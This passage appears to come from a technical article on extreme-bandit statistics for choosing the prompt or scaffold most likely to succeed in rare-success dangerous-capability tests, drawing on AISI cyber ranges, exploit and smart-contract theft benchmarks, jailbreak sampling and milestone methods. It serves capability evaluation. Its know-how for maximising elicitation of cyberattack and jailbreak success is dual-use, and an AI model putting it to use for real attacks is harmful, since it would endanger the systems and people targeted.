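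Max-Median does not require the user to supply $b$. Bhatt and colleagues prove that its regret vanishes in the strong sense if the best arm's $\beta$ is greater than $1/\alpha^*$, whatever the $\beta$ of the other arms. The user still has to reduce the rate of random exploration at a speed that depends on $\alpha^*$. Baudry and colleagues raise a possible problem with the proof, and their experiments show that such a result can mean little at a finite budget. With five power-law arms and 50,000 runs, Max-Median ran the best arm fewer than 35 times in at least a quarter of the simulations.

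### When the expected maximum is infinite

All these bounds require a tail index above 1. When the index is 1 or less, the probability of a high score falls so slowly that the area under $Cx^{-\alpha}$ is infinite. The expected score of a single run is then infinite, and so is the expected best of any number of runs.

Extreme regret is meaningless when the best configuration's scores have an infinite mean. The oracle's expected best score is then infinite, and so is that of any method that runs the configuration even once, so neither their difference nor their ratio is defined. A method could run the best configuration once in a million runs and still have the same infinite expected best score as the oracle.

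ExtremeHunter can forecast an infinite maximum for a configuration even when the tail index $\alpha$ is above 1 and the true mean is finite. It does this whenever its estimate of $1/\alpha$ plus the margin of error is 1 or more. Even if the estimate is exactly right, a finite forecast requires a margin below about 0.33 for an index of 1.5, and below 0.09 for an index of 1.1. When $b$ is 1, the smaller margin takes about 49 times as many runs as the larger one, so a tester with a small budget may never be able to rule out an infinite mean.

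The search is still useful when the expected value is infinite, because every actual score is finite. With $C = 1$, the best of 1,000 runs has a median of about 3,200 for an index of 0.9 and 128 for an index of 1.5. The configuration with an index of 0.9 has the heavier tail and is the better choice, and a tester could use the median to define the goal.

Another option is to take the logarithm of every score. Bhatt and colleagues point out that this turns a power-law tail into an exponential one, whose expected maximum is always finite. The highest score remains the highest, and Max-Median makes the same choices as before because it uses only the order of the scores. But the regret now measures differences on a logarithmic scale, so going from 10 to 100 counts as much as going from 100 to 1,000. This suits a tester who cares about the order of magnitude of the harm. A tester who cares about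 the total number of computers an attack could reach would want the original scale.

### Why the best score is an unreliable guide

A simple way to find the configuration with the heaviest tail is to run each one equally often and choose the one with the highest score. Baudry and colleagues show that this can pick the wrong configuration surprisingly often, because a single lucky run can give a configuration with a lighter tail the highest score.

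If the two configurations with power-law indices of 1.5 and 2 each get 1,000 runs, the best score of the heavier-tailed one is typically around $1{,}000^{1/1.5} = 100$. Each run of the lighter-tailed one exceeds 100 with probability $100^{-2}$, or one in 10,000. The chance that at least one of its 1,000 runs does so is about 10%, which is also roughly the chance that the tester picks the wrong configuration.

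In general, if the indices are $\alpha_1$ and the larger $\alpha_2$, the chance of error falls roughly as $n^{-\delta}$, where

$$\delta = \frac{\alpha_2}{\alpha_1} - 1.$$

Baudry and colleagues call $\delta$ the *tail gap*. In the example it is 1/3, so halving the error takes about eight times as many runs, but if the indices are 1.5 and 1.6, it takes about 33,000 times as many. They prove an upper limit on the error that follows this rate apart from logarithmic factors. They also prove that the error can't fall faster than $n^{-(1+\delta)}$, and so can't fall exponentially, whereas it would when comparing the averages of light-tailed scores.

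QoMax solves this by dividing the runs into batches and comparing the medians of the batch maxima. One lucky run can now spoil only one batch. For the median to mislead, roughly half the batches have to be misleading, and because the batches are independent, this becomes exponentially less likely as their number grows. If there are $m$ batches and each is large enough, the chance of ranking two configurations wrongly is at most

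$$2e^{-cm},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant that depends on the two distributions. For the indices of 1.5 and 2, batches of ten runs give approximately these results:

| Runs of each configuration | Wrong choice using the highest score | Wrong choice using QoMax |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19% | 10% |
| 300 | 14% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 10% | Less than 0.01% |

The regret from a wrong choice grows as $n^{1/\alpha^*}$, so the probability of a wrong choice has to shrink fast enough to offset that growth. If it shrank only as a small power of the number of exploratory runs, exploration would have to take a large part of the budget. With QoMax-ETC, it shrinks exponentially in the number of batches, so that number only has to grow somewhat faster than $\ln n$.

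The result is weaker for QoMax-SDA, the version that doesn't need to know the budget. Baudry and colleagues prove that its regret vanishes in the strong sense for exponential tails, but for power laws they prove this only in the weak sense.

QoMax compares tails without using expected values, so it works even when the tail index is below 1. The regret bound still requires a finite expected maximum. With tails this heavy, a tester could use QoMax to find the best configuration with high probability, even though extreme regret would be undefined.

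### What changes when scores have a ceiling

Wasted runs usually lower the expected best score much less when scores have a ceiling. *Put CASH on Bandits* starts with an argument that holds for any scores between 0 and a ceiling. If a method wastes $N$ of its $n$ runs, the probability that the best score would have come from one of them is $N/n$, and the loss can't exceed the ceiling. The regret is therefore at most the ceiling times $N/n$. This bound is loose. For uniform scores, wasting half the runs lowers the expected best score by 0.1%, not 50%.

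*Put CASH on Bandits* then limits how many runs MaxUCB can waste on an inferior configuration. The limit uses the constants $L$ and $U$, which describe how many scores fall near a configuration's ceiling. If $\Delta$ is the gap between the expected best scores of the two configurations and $\eta$ is MaxUCB's exploration setting, the number of wasted runs is at most

$$\frac{n^{\,1-2L\eta\sqrt{\Delta}}}{1-2L\eta\sqrt{\Delta}} + 2\eta\sqrt{Un}\,\ln n.$$

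Here $L$ belongs to the best configuration and $U$ to the inferior one. A large $L$ helps because the best configuration soon produces results near its maximum, and a small $U$ helps because the inferior one rarely gets close to its own.

Suppose the budget is a million runs, $U$ is 5, $\Delta$ is 0.04 and $\eta$ is 0.5. If $L$ is 1, MaxUCB uses the inferior configuration in at most 11% of runs. If $L$ is 0.1, the limit rises to 80%. If $L$ is zero, the limit exceeds the whole budget, so it guarantees nothing.

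*Put CASH on Bandits* finds that $L$ is close to zero for heavy-tailed scores. $L$ can be this small even if the test has a maximum score. For example, if we take scores from the power law with an index of 1.5, cap them at 100, and divide by 100, $L$ is only about 0.005, and the bound is useless even for a million runs. Only one run in 1,000 reaches the cap, so a search with a few hundred runs will behave much as it would without the cap.

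Methods designed for heavy tails can do badly when many scores are instead close to the ceiling. This was the case on the machine-learning benchmarks in *Put CASH on Bandits*, where QoMax-SDA was among the worst performers, along with ordinary UCB.

The bound from Huang and colleagues shows how cheap exploration can be with a ceiling. If $a$ again measures how rare scores near the ceiling are, with a value of 1 for uniform scores, the regret of their method with suitable settings is of order

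$$\frac{\ln n}{n^{1+1/a}}.$$

The $\ln n$ comes from the number of runs of inferior configurations. Huang and colleagues prove that any method that rarely runs inferior configurations, whatever the ceilings and the values of $a$, must still run each of them a number of times that grows at least in proportion to $\ln n$. The rest of the expression is roughly how much each such run lowers the expected best score. With 1,000 scores, that is about a millionth of a point if the scores are uniform and about 0.18 points if they follow a power law with index 1.5. The 0.18 points is more than a tenth of the median score of a single run.

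## Are the results of capability tests heavy-tailed?

Methods such as ExtremeHunter are designed for heavy-tailed scores, so a tester needs to know whether capability tests produce them. Researchers describe the success of language models as heavy-tailed, but the term can refer to the scores of one configuration, success rates or waiting times.

A configuration's scores are heavy-tailed if a few of its many runs on the same task score far higher than the rest. The theorems about heavy-tailed bandits assume this.

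Success rates can vary enormously between configurations or tasks. Suppose 95 of 100 configurations succeed less than once in 1,000 runs, and the other five succeed in a fifth of their runs. A tester would gain a lot by finding one of those five. But no success rate can exceed 1, and each run still scores either 0 or 1, so the theorems don't apply.

*Waiting times*, the numbers of attempts up to the first success, can be heavy-tailed too. If runs are independent, this happens only when the data combine tasks or configurations with very different success rates. For example, a model may solve most tasks within a few attempts and need thousands for the rest. For one configuration on one task with success rate $p$, the probability of needing more than $k$ attempts is $(1-p)^k$, which shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows, so the tail isn't heavy.

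### Scores with a fixed maximum

Whether a configuration's scores can be heavy-tailed depends mostly on what they measure. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) reports tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on three benchmarks with different kinds of score. ExploitGym is pass or fail. The model has to write a working exploit for each of 898 known flaws, and it succeeded on 157 within the two-hour time limit. ExploitBench divides the work on each flaw into 16 capabilities and counts how many the model demonstrates. SCONE-bench adds up the money the model steals in a simulation. Another common score is speed-up, which measures how much faster a model makes a program run.

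| Score | Highest possible value | Can one configuration's scores be heavy-tailed? |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 | No |
| Steps or capabilities completed | The number on the list | No |
| Speed-up of a program | A limit that depends on the hardware | Possibly, well below the limit |
| Money taken | The money held by the targets | Possibly, well below the total |

The best-documented step counts come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks for the model to attack. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. Another, Cooling Tower, has seven steps and simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

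According to *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the best run by any model released up to February 2026 completed 22 of the 32 steps. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete takeovers. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder range with stronger security and no planted way in.

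| Reported | Range | Model | Runs that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None (average of 16 steps) |
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 (average of 22 steps) |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
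| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

According to the newsletter *Security Jujitsu*, Opus 4.6's runs on The Last Ones ranged from 11 to 22 completed steps. But its best run was only about 1.4 times its average of 16, and Mythos Preview's best, at 32 steps, was about 1.5 times its average. If the scores followed a power law with an index of 1.5, the best of ten runs would on average be about four times the mean.

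A longer range would not necessarily produce a heavy tail. Suppose a run has a 95% chance of completing each step and stops at its first failure. About 19% of runs would complete at least 32 steps, 4% at least 64 and 0.1% at least 128, which is an exponential decline. The tail could be heavier if a few runs found a much better approach that raised their chance of completing each later step.

Once a run finishes the task, the best score can't rise any further. A model that finishes 30% of the time has a 97% chance of finishing at least once in ten runs, so by best score it looks much like one that finishes 60% of the time. Testers then have to compare success rates. On Zero Energy, even the success rates of the two Astra models are the same, but the models differ in the time and money they need. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*,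 gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. One GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

### Speed-ups

Speed-ups have no built-in maximum. In 2025, METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* tested whether models could write faster kernels, the small programs that carry out an AI system's basic calculations on a graphics chip. Most models got 300 attempts at each problem, and METR counted only the fastest correct program, as in an extreme bandit. OpenAI's o3-mini made the kernels 1.81 times as fast on average. Taking the best result from any model for each problem raised the average to 2.01. The speed-up was at least 6.5 on 5.4% of the problems, and the largest was 30.

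These models are now old, and speed-ups have grown. The web page *Claude Opus 4.6*, which summarises an Anthropic system card, reports a speed-up of 190× for Opus 4.6 on a hard kernel task and 399× for Mythos Preview.

METR's speed-ups look heavy-tailed. Of the 219 problems, about 12 had a speed-up of 6.5 or more, and one reached 30. Comparing the counts above these two thresholds, as ExtremeHunter does, gives a tail index of about 1.6. But each speed-up comes from a different problem, and some problems started with much slower code than others, so the figures don't indicate how much one configuration's results would vary on a single problem.

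METR also found that the average speed-up grew as a smooth power law in the number of attempts, and was still growing after 200 to 300 attempts. This growth need not mean that the scores are heavy-tailed, because the attempts were not independent. METR's agent started each new attempt from an earlier program or from the original code, choosing partly by speed, so small gains can multiply. Ten successive improvements of 10% make a program 2.6 times as fast, although no single attempt achieves anything unusual. If the attempts were independent, the same growth would suggest a heavy tail, because the best of $n$ heavy-tailed scores grows like $n^{1/\alpha}$.

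Hardware limits how much faster a kernel can run. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), from the chip maker NVIDIA, calculates the fastest possible time for each of 235 kernels and scores models by how much of the remaining gap they close, so the score has a known maximum, unlike an open-ended speed-up. Current code can still be far from the hardware limit. In *KernelShift* (2026), agents made code between 2.4 and 19.8 times as fast as the version they started from. On two of the four collections of kernels, expert programmers reached only 7–8% of the theoretical limit and the leading agents two to three times that, which leaves room for a further speed-up of roughly four to seven times. Speed-ups could have a heavy tail within that range, but the tail would have to end at the hardware limit.

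Measurement errors are also more dangerous on an open-ended scale. METR removed one result that was far too fast, apparently because the program had been given memory that still contained the correct answer and so had nothing to compute. This result could have become the maximum on a speed-up scale, whereas a pass-or-fail test would have counted it as one more success.

### Money

The case for heavy tails is strongest for results measured in money, because wealth itself is heavy-tailed. Xiao, Killian and colleagues worked with Anthropic to build the original SCONE-bench from 405 *smart contracts*, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money automatically. Real attackers had exploited all of them between 2020 and 2025. An agent gets up to an hour to find a flaw in a contract and steal its money on a simulated copy of the blockchain.

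To make sure that the models hadn't learned about the attacks in training, Xiao and colleagues looked separately at contracts exploited after the training data ended. The models stole up to $4.6 million from 19 of these. Two of the 19 accounted for 92% of the money, and the other 17 averaged about $22,000 each.

This unevenness comes mainly from the targets, because revenue depended mostly on how much money the contract held. Xiao and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between revenue and several measures of an attack's complexity. A tester who ran one configuration repeatedly against one contract could never steal more than was available there, however heavy-tailed the totals are across contracts.

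The attacker's skill made some difference too. On a contract called FPC, GPT-5 stole $1.12 million and Claude Opus 4.5 stole $3.5 million, because Opus also attacked other pools of money with the same weakness. Both would have received the same pass-or-fail score. If one configuration sometimes stopped at the first pool and sometimes drained all of them, its revenue could vary a lot between runs.

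Xiao and colleagues nevertheless report that the gain from additional runs on this benchmark had shrunk over the previous year. They attribute this to newer models finding the best line of attack more efficiently. If the tail index were 2, the best of eight runs would typically bring in almost three times as much as a single run, regardless of how good the model was.

For a 2026 version of the test, Cheng and colleagues used 12 newer exploits and counted the best of eight runs on each. Mythos Preview stole $35 million, $15 million more than the next-best model, mainly because it was the only one to exploit every contract. A total like this can change by millions of dollars when a model solves one more problem. Mythos Preview can now raise its total only by extracting more from the same contracts.

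So neither speed-ups nor stolen money is good evidence that scores within a configuration are heavy-tailed. To check, a tester would have to run one configuration many times on one task, with no attempt building on another, and publish every score rather than only the best.

### How much configurations differ

There is better evidence that configurations differ. In 2026, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared scaffolds using the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of 18 models on a range of tasks. In the most extreme cases, switching from a general-purpose scaffold to a specialised one achieved the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Weitzman's rule ranks pass-or-fail configurations by success rate per dollar, so cutting the cost a hundredfold improves a configuration's ranking as much as raising its success rate a hundredfold. After accounting for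 the benchmark and the price, the choice of scaffold explained more of the differences in performance than the choice of model did.

The best scaffold also depends on the model. On GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, switching to a specialised scaffold helped some models and hurt others, although on a scientific programming benchmark it helped every model. The best configuration for last year's model may therefore not be the best for a new one. To measure a model's maximum capability, Gundlach and colleagues recommend trying several scaffolds and taking the best result.

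None of this establishes that the results are heavy-tailed. The leaderboard typically tests each model with only two scaffolds per benchmark, and two results are too few to determine the shape of a distribution. Gundlach and colleagues also caution that the specialised scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks, and that the comparisons depend on the general-purpose scaffold used as a baseline.

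### The power law of repeated attempts

Waiting times do have a well-documented heavy tail. When researchers give a model many attempts at a set of problems, the share still unsolved often falls as a power of the number of attempts. For any single problem, however, the chance that every attempt fails should fall exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) investigated this discrepancy in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using earlier data on small Pythia models solving 128 mathematics problems and on jailbreaks of larger models with 159 harmful requests. The failure rate for each problem or request did fall exponentially, while the average over all of them followed a power law in nearly every case.

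The explanation lies in how many problems have very low success rates. Let $f(p)$ be the density of success rates across the problems. A problem with success rate $p$ is still unsolved after $k$ independent attempts with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the expected share of unsolved problems is

$$U(k) = \int_0^1 (1-p)^k f(p)\,dp.$$

When $k$ is large, $(1-p)^k$ is close to $e^{-kp}$ for small $p$ and practically zero otherwise, so only success rates near zero matter. Suppose that the density there is $f(p) \approx Cp^{b-1}$, where $C$ and $b$ are positive constants. Substituting $z = kp$, as Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) do in *More Bang for the Buck*, gives

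$$U(k) \approx \int_0^\infty e^{-kp}\,C p^{b-1}\,dp = \frac{C}{k^b}\int_0^\infty e^{-z} z^{b-1}\,dz = C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}.$$

Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that if the unsolved share follows a power law, then under mild conditions the density of success rates near zero must have this form.

The density of success rates is flat near zero if $b$ is 1, and success rates concentrate near zero if $b$ is smaller. For example, suppose $b = 0.5$ and the share of problems with a success rate below $x$ is $\sqrt{x}$. Half the problems then have a success rate below 25%, a tenth are below 1%, and a hundredth are below 0.01%. The formula gives an unsolved share of about 9% after 100 attempts and 0.9% after 10,000. If every problem instead had the average success rate of one in three, 100 attempts would practically always be enough to solve it.

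$U(k)$ is also the probability that a randomly chosen problem needs more than $k$ attempts, so $b$ is the tail index of the waiting time. A problem with success rate $p$ takes $1/p$ attempts on average. The contribution of success rates between 0 and some small value $\delta$ to the overall mean is therefore

$$\int_0^\delta \frac{1}{p}\,C p^{b-1}\,dp = C\int_0^\delta p^{b-2}\,dp.$$

This equals $C\delta^{b-1}/(b-1)$ if $b$ is greater than 1, and is infinite if $b$ is 1 or less. In the example, a model solves more than half the problems within three attempts, yet the mean waiting time is infinite. Meir and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of several models and datasets in which exponents below 1 were more common.

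A real test has a limited number of problems, so the average number of attempts per problem is finite if the model can solve them all. But that average depends heavily on the hardest few problems and on when the tester gives up. In the example, a tester who stops after 100 attempts on a problem makes about 17 attempts per problem on average, and one who stops after 10,000 makes about 176. The share of problems solved within a fixed number of attempts is a more stable way to compare configurations.

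The unsolved share doesn't always follow a power law. Attempts to jailbreak Llama 3 8B succeeded on every request within the sampling budget, so there was no large group of nearly impossible requests, and the unsolved share fell faster than any power law. If a model has no chance on some tasks, the unsolved share instead levels off above zero. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved none of the challenges in the hardest category of its FrontierCyber test, which uses real software and hardware, and left most of the medium and hard ones unsolved. These failures alone can't show whether the model's success rate on a challenge is zero or one in a million.

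Schaeffer and colleagues suggest two reasons for the pattern. Benchmark designers choose problems with a spread of difficulty, and researchers may pay more attention to results that follow a striking law. If so, the exponent partly reflects how people build tests, and a new set of tasks could have a different exponent or none.

### What the power law implies for choosing a configuration

The power law of repeated attempts does not justify using ExtremeHunter or another method for heavy-tailed scores. Every attempt in these studies passes or fails, so a configuration has no high scores from which to forecast even higher ones.

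The law also describes how success rates vary across problems, while a tester choosing among configurations usually has one problem and many ways to attempt it. Success rates across configurations might follow a similar pattern, but Schaeffer and colleagues did not test this. If testers drop configurations that seem hopeless, they also remove the part of the distribution that would produce the power law.

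Even if configurations did follow the law, $b$ would depend only on success rates near zero, so it would describe the worst configurations, whereas the tester wants to find the best. Two sets of configurations could have the same $b$ and $C$ even if the highest success rate were 1% in one set and 90% in the other. Schaeffer and colleagues needed a separate parameter for the highest success rate to fit their data well, because it was often only about 1% or 10%.

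Failures are still informative when success rates vary widely. In the example with $b = 0.5$, the first attempt at a problem has a 33% chance of success. The chance for the next attempt falls to 20% after one failure, 4% after ten, and 0.5% after 100. If configurations varied in the same way, a tester who kept running one that had failed 100 times would be passing up much better odds with others.

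Meir and colleagues show how much this can matter by comparing two strategies for a large pool of problems. Persisting means working on each problem until the model solves it, and taking turns means trying every problem once before returning to the failures. When $b$ is below 1, the number of problems solved by persisting grows only as the number of attempts to the power $b$, while the number solved by taking turns grows in proportion to the attempts until fresh problems run out. For the example, 10,000 attempts would solve about 70 problems by persisting and about 3,300 by taking turns. Meir and colleagues prove that no other way of dividing independent attempts solves more problems on average than taking turns. The advantage remains with an imperfect grader if its false positive and false negative rates add up to less than 1.

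Their goal is to solve as many problems as possible, while a tester is looking for one dangerous success. The tester may also have only 10 or 20 configurations to try, which limits the gain from switching between them.

The exponent is more directly useful if a tester has to choose one configuration for a whole set of tasks. Suppose configuration F leaves a share of about $0.3k^{-0.3}$ unsolved after $k$ attempts at each task, and configuration G leaves about $0.9k^{-0.6}$. After ten attempts, F has 15% of the tasks left and G has 23%. The shares are equal at about 39 attempts, and after 1,000, F has 3.8% left and G has 1.4%. A tester who compared them on only a few attempts per task would pick F, even if they could run 1,000 attempts and would solve more tasks with G.

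## What can be learned when a run only passes or fails?

Most extreme-bandit algorithms learn from scores that are good but not the best. Runs that can only pass or fail produce no such scores, so until the first pass a tester can learn only from failures.

### Two arms that look the same

Streeter and Smith illustrate the difficulty with two arms. One returns 1 with probability 0.005 and the other with probability 0.001. Otherwise both return 1/2, and the player doesn't know which arm is which. They call any attempt to maximize the highest payoff here "hopeless". Every pull returns 1/2 until the first 1, and after that the maximum can't improve. The same arms are manageable in an ordinary bandit, where the goal is the highest total payoff, because every further 1 adds to the total and it remains useful to know which arm is better.

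With 400 runs, the chances of at least one success are as follows.

| Use of the 400 runs | Probability of at least one success |
|---|---|
| All on the better arm | 86.5% |
| 200 on each arm | 70.0% |
| All on one arm picked at random | 59.8% |
| All on the worse arm | 33.0% |

The equal split beats a random commitment because extra runs of the same arm bring diminishing returns. An equal split always includes the first 200 runs of the better arm, which have a 63.3% chance of producing a success. The next 200 runs add only 23.2 percentage points to that chance.

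The equal split is also the best that anyone can do without knowing more. A tester who commits at random fails with a probability of 40.2%, the ordinary average of 13.5% and 67.0%. With an equal split, the probability of failure is

$$0.995^{200} \times 0.999^{200} = \sqrt{0.995^{400} \times 0.999^{400}} \approx 30.0\%,$$

which is the geometric mean of the same two numbers. The geometric mean of two different numbers is always below their average, and the same argument rules out every uneven split. Adaptive methods can't improve on this, because before the first success they have only a string of failures to react to, and after it their choices no longer matter. Even so, the equal split needs about 667 runs to match what the better arm achieves in 400. The general impossibility theorem extends this problem to arbitrarily large budgets.

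An equal split does even better when a tester has many tasks and the best configuration differs between them. In another of Streeter and Smith's examples, one heuristic succeeds in 10% of runs on half the problems and never on the rest, and a second heuristic does the reverse. With 100 runs per problem, either heuristic alone solves about half the problems, while an equal split solves 99.5%.

Hard capability tests often resemble the two-arm example. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at AISI's Zero Energy range, and a count of passes can't show which prompt or scaffold came closest. AISI typically gave recent models about ten runs on The Last Ones and five on each of its smaller hacking challenges. With ten runs of each arm in the example, there is a 94% chance that all 20 fail. Wu and Hilton (2024) similarly note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that if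 a probability is far below $1/n$, the observed rate in $n$ samples is almost always zero, whether it is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$.

It would take about 1,000 runs of each arm to tell the two apart by their successes with 95% reliability. By then the tester would have seen about six successes, and the first, which is enough to show that the task can be done, would have come much earlier.

### Learning from failures

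Failures before the first success give the tester a little information, because each is slightly more likely to come from the worse arm. Streeter and Smith therefore go slightly too far when they write that the player gains no information before then. If one arm has failed 200 times and the other is untried, the probability that the first is the better arm drops from 50% to 31%, so the next run should go to the untried arm. If the tester starts with the same beliefs about both arms, following this reasoning splits the runs equally between them.

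When the beliefs differ, failures can move runs from one configuration to another. Suppose a tester's experience with a new scaffold, H, is worth about 50 earlier runs with one success, and experience with a familiar scaffold, J, is worth 1,000 runs with ten successes. If beta distributions, a standard choice for unknown probabilities, describe these beliefs, the chance that the next run succeeds after $f$ further failures is

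$$\frac{1}{50+f} \text{ for H} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{10}{1{,}000+f} \text{ for J}.$$

H starts with an estimated success rate of 2% and J with 1%, so the tester runs H. After 50 failures, H's estimate has also fallen to 1%. From then on, the tester runs J about ten times for every run of H, because the tester was more certain about J and each failure lowers J's estimate less.

If failures of one scaffold give no information about the other, the best policy for any budget is to always run the one with the higher current chance of success. With 200 runs, this policy has an 88.0% chance of finding a success under the tester's own beliefs, compared with 87.4% for an equal split, 84.0% for using only J and 80.3% for using only H. Updating therefore gains very little over an equal split here. It can also mislead the tester, because even if H's true success rate is 2%, there is a 36% chance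 that its first 50 runs all fail.

### How reliable does an earlier signal have to be?

Because testers learn so little from failed runs, they look for a signal that varies before the first success, such as partial progress. This signal will sometimes favour the wrong configuration. In the two-arm example, we can calculate how often it has to favour the right one.

| How often the signal picks the better arm | Success if all 400 runs go to its pick | Best division of the runs (pick / other) | Success with the best division |
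|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.8% | 200 / 200 | 70.0% |
| 63% | 66.7% | 266 / 134 | 71.0% |
| 70% | 70.5% | 306 / 94 | 72.5% |
| 80% | 75.8% | 373 / 27 | 76.0% |
| 90% | 81.2% | 400 / 0 | 81.2% |

A tester who relies entirely on the signal does worse than an equal split unless the signal is right at least 69% of the time. A less accurate signal is still worth using, but only to make the split somewhat unequal. These figures also assume obtaining the signal takes no resources.

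### Milestones

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the *milestone method* for tasks that models almost never complete. Evaluators divide the task into steps, start the model at each step as if it had completed the earlier ones, and multiply the success rates to estimate how often it would complete the whole task.

Suppose the task in the two-arm example consists of four equally hard steps. Success rates of 0.5% and 0.1% for the whole task then correspond to about 27% and 18% per step. About 120 single-step runs per arm, 30 of each step, are enough to pick the better arm with 95% reliability, compared with 1,000 runs of the whole task per arm.

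Whether this helps depends on how much of the budget a step run uses, because no step run can complete the whole task. If a step run uses a quarter as much as a full run, the 240 step runs take the place of 60 full runs. The tester can then use the remaining 340 full runs on the arm that did better, for a 79% chance of success. If a step run uses as much as a full run, only 160 full runs remain and the chance is 53%, compared with 70% for the equal split.

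Milestones also measure only one route to the goal. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested the method on ten tasks that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5-turbo could sometimes complete, so that they could compare its estimates with the real success rates. They used 100 full runs and 100 samples per milestone. When a full run counted only if it passed every milestone in order, the real rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval on just one task. When any correct final answer counted, the real rate fell outside the interval on seven of the ten tasks, and the method consistently underestimated it. They had chosen highly sequential tasks, which should have suited the method.

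A configuration that is good at finding other routes will therefore look worse than it is. This matters for a test like Zero Energy, which has no planted way in. According to Constantin, the models that solved it formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. A list of milestones would have been hard to write in advance.

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* that the prepared starting points can also differ from the situations a model gets itself into, and that attempts may share a hidden cause. Suppose one configuration finds a good plan in 20% of runs and then passes all four steps, and otherwise passes none. Testing each step separately would give 20%, for a product of 0.16%, although the true rate is 20%. A configuration that independently passes each step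 30% of the time has a product of 0.81%, so the milestone method would rank it first even though it succeeds far less often.

Sometimes the milestones are too hard as well. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed a four-milestone task from the original paper on which Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra both failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. The record contains nothing to separate the two models. (What such a record implies about the risk is a separate matter.)

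Phuong and colleagues also proposed letting a human expert choose among several possible next actions at each step. The method lowers the estimated success rate according to how much the expert helped, multiplying it by $1/(i(i+1))$ each time the expert picks the model's $i$th most likely suggestion. Even when the expert always accepts the first suggestion, this halves the estimate at every step, so a ten-step task that the model can do easily gets an estimate of about 0.1%. Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates had little correlation with the real success rates, which makes them a poor basis for choosing a configuration.

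### Partial scores

A tester can instead start every run from the beginning and record how far it gets. Any of these runs might still succeed outright, so measuring progress requires no extra runs. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* used the number of completed steps to compare models on The Last Ones when none could finish it. With 10 million tokens per run, the average rose from 1.7 of the 32 steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, although both would have scored zero on a pass-or-fail measure.

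Partial scores help if the configuration that most often gets far is also the most likely to finish. This was not true in one instance from Streeter and Smith's scheduling data, where one rule did about as well as the best rule up to a score of about 0.9 but had no chance of scoring higher.

The same could happen in a cyberattack test. Suppose one configuration always completes 20 of 32 steps and then gets stuck, while another finishes in 5% of runs and otherwise stops after eight steps. They average 20 and 9.2 steps. In ten runs of each, the second configuration has a 60% chance of never finishing, and a tester would then reject the only configuration that can finish.

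Steps may also test the wrong skill. When Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete the industrial range Cooling Tower in April 2026, AISI cautioned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. If another configuration were better at the industrial part but got stuck in the same place, its results would not show the difference.

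### The probability of a target output

Language models assign a probability to every possible next token. A tester can multiply the probabilities of the tokens in a particular text to calculate how likely a model is to write it, even if it has never done so. A text with a probability of one in a million and another with one in a billion would both almost certainly be absent from 400 runs, but this calculation shows how much more likely the first is.

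*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* uses such probabilities for requests about dangerous substances, and includes an experiment on allocating a budget. A tester could generate attack prompts with Claude 3.5 Haiku or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was better but more expensive. After trying 100 to 1,000 prompts from each, the tester had to forecast which model would produce the most effective prompt for the same total cost. The forecasts were right in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always picking the model that was more often the right choice. When the actual results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

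The calculation covers only one wording of a correct answer, and the paper notes that a correct answer can take many forms. Suppose one prompt produces the target sentence with a probability of $10^{-6}$ and never leads to any other correct answer. Another produces it with a probability of only $10^{-8}$, but leads to some correct answer with a probability of $10^{-4}$. The calculation would rate the first prompt 100 times higher, even though it is 100 times less likely to produce a correct answer. The problem is worse for a long cyberattack, where the model reacts to what it finds and there is no single text to aim for. Testers can instead sample many answers and count the useful ones, but then they again miss very rare successes.

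### Easier tasks

METR's (2024) guidelines advise testers to use the highest-performing version of a model and scaffold. Testers who can't run every version on the real test can choose some and justify the choice, for example with results on a relevant benchmark. Easier benchmark tasks are useful for this only if they are neither trivial nor nearly impossible. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that every leading model had fully solved AISI's basic hacking tasks by February 2026, so those tasks can no longer show which leading model is better.

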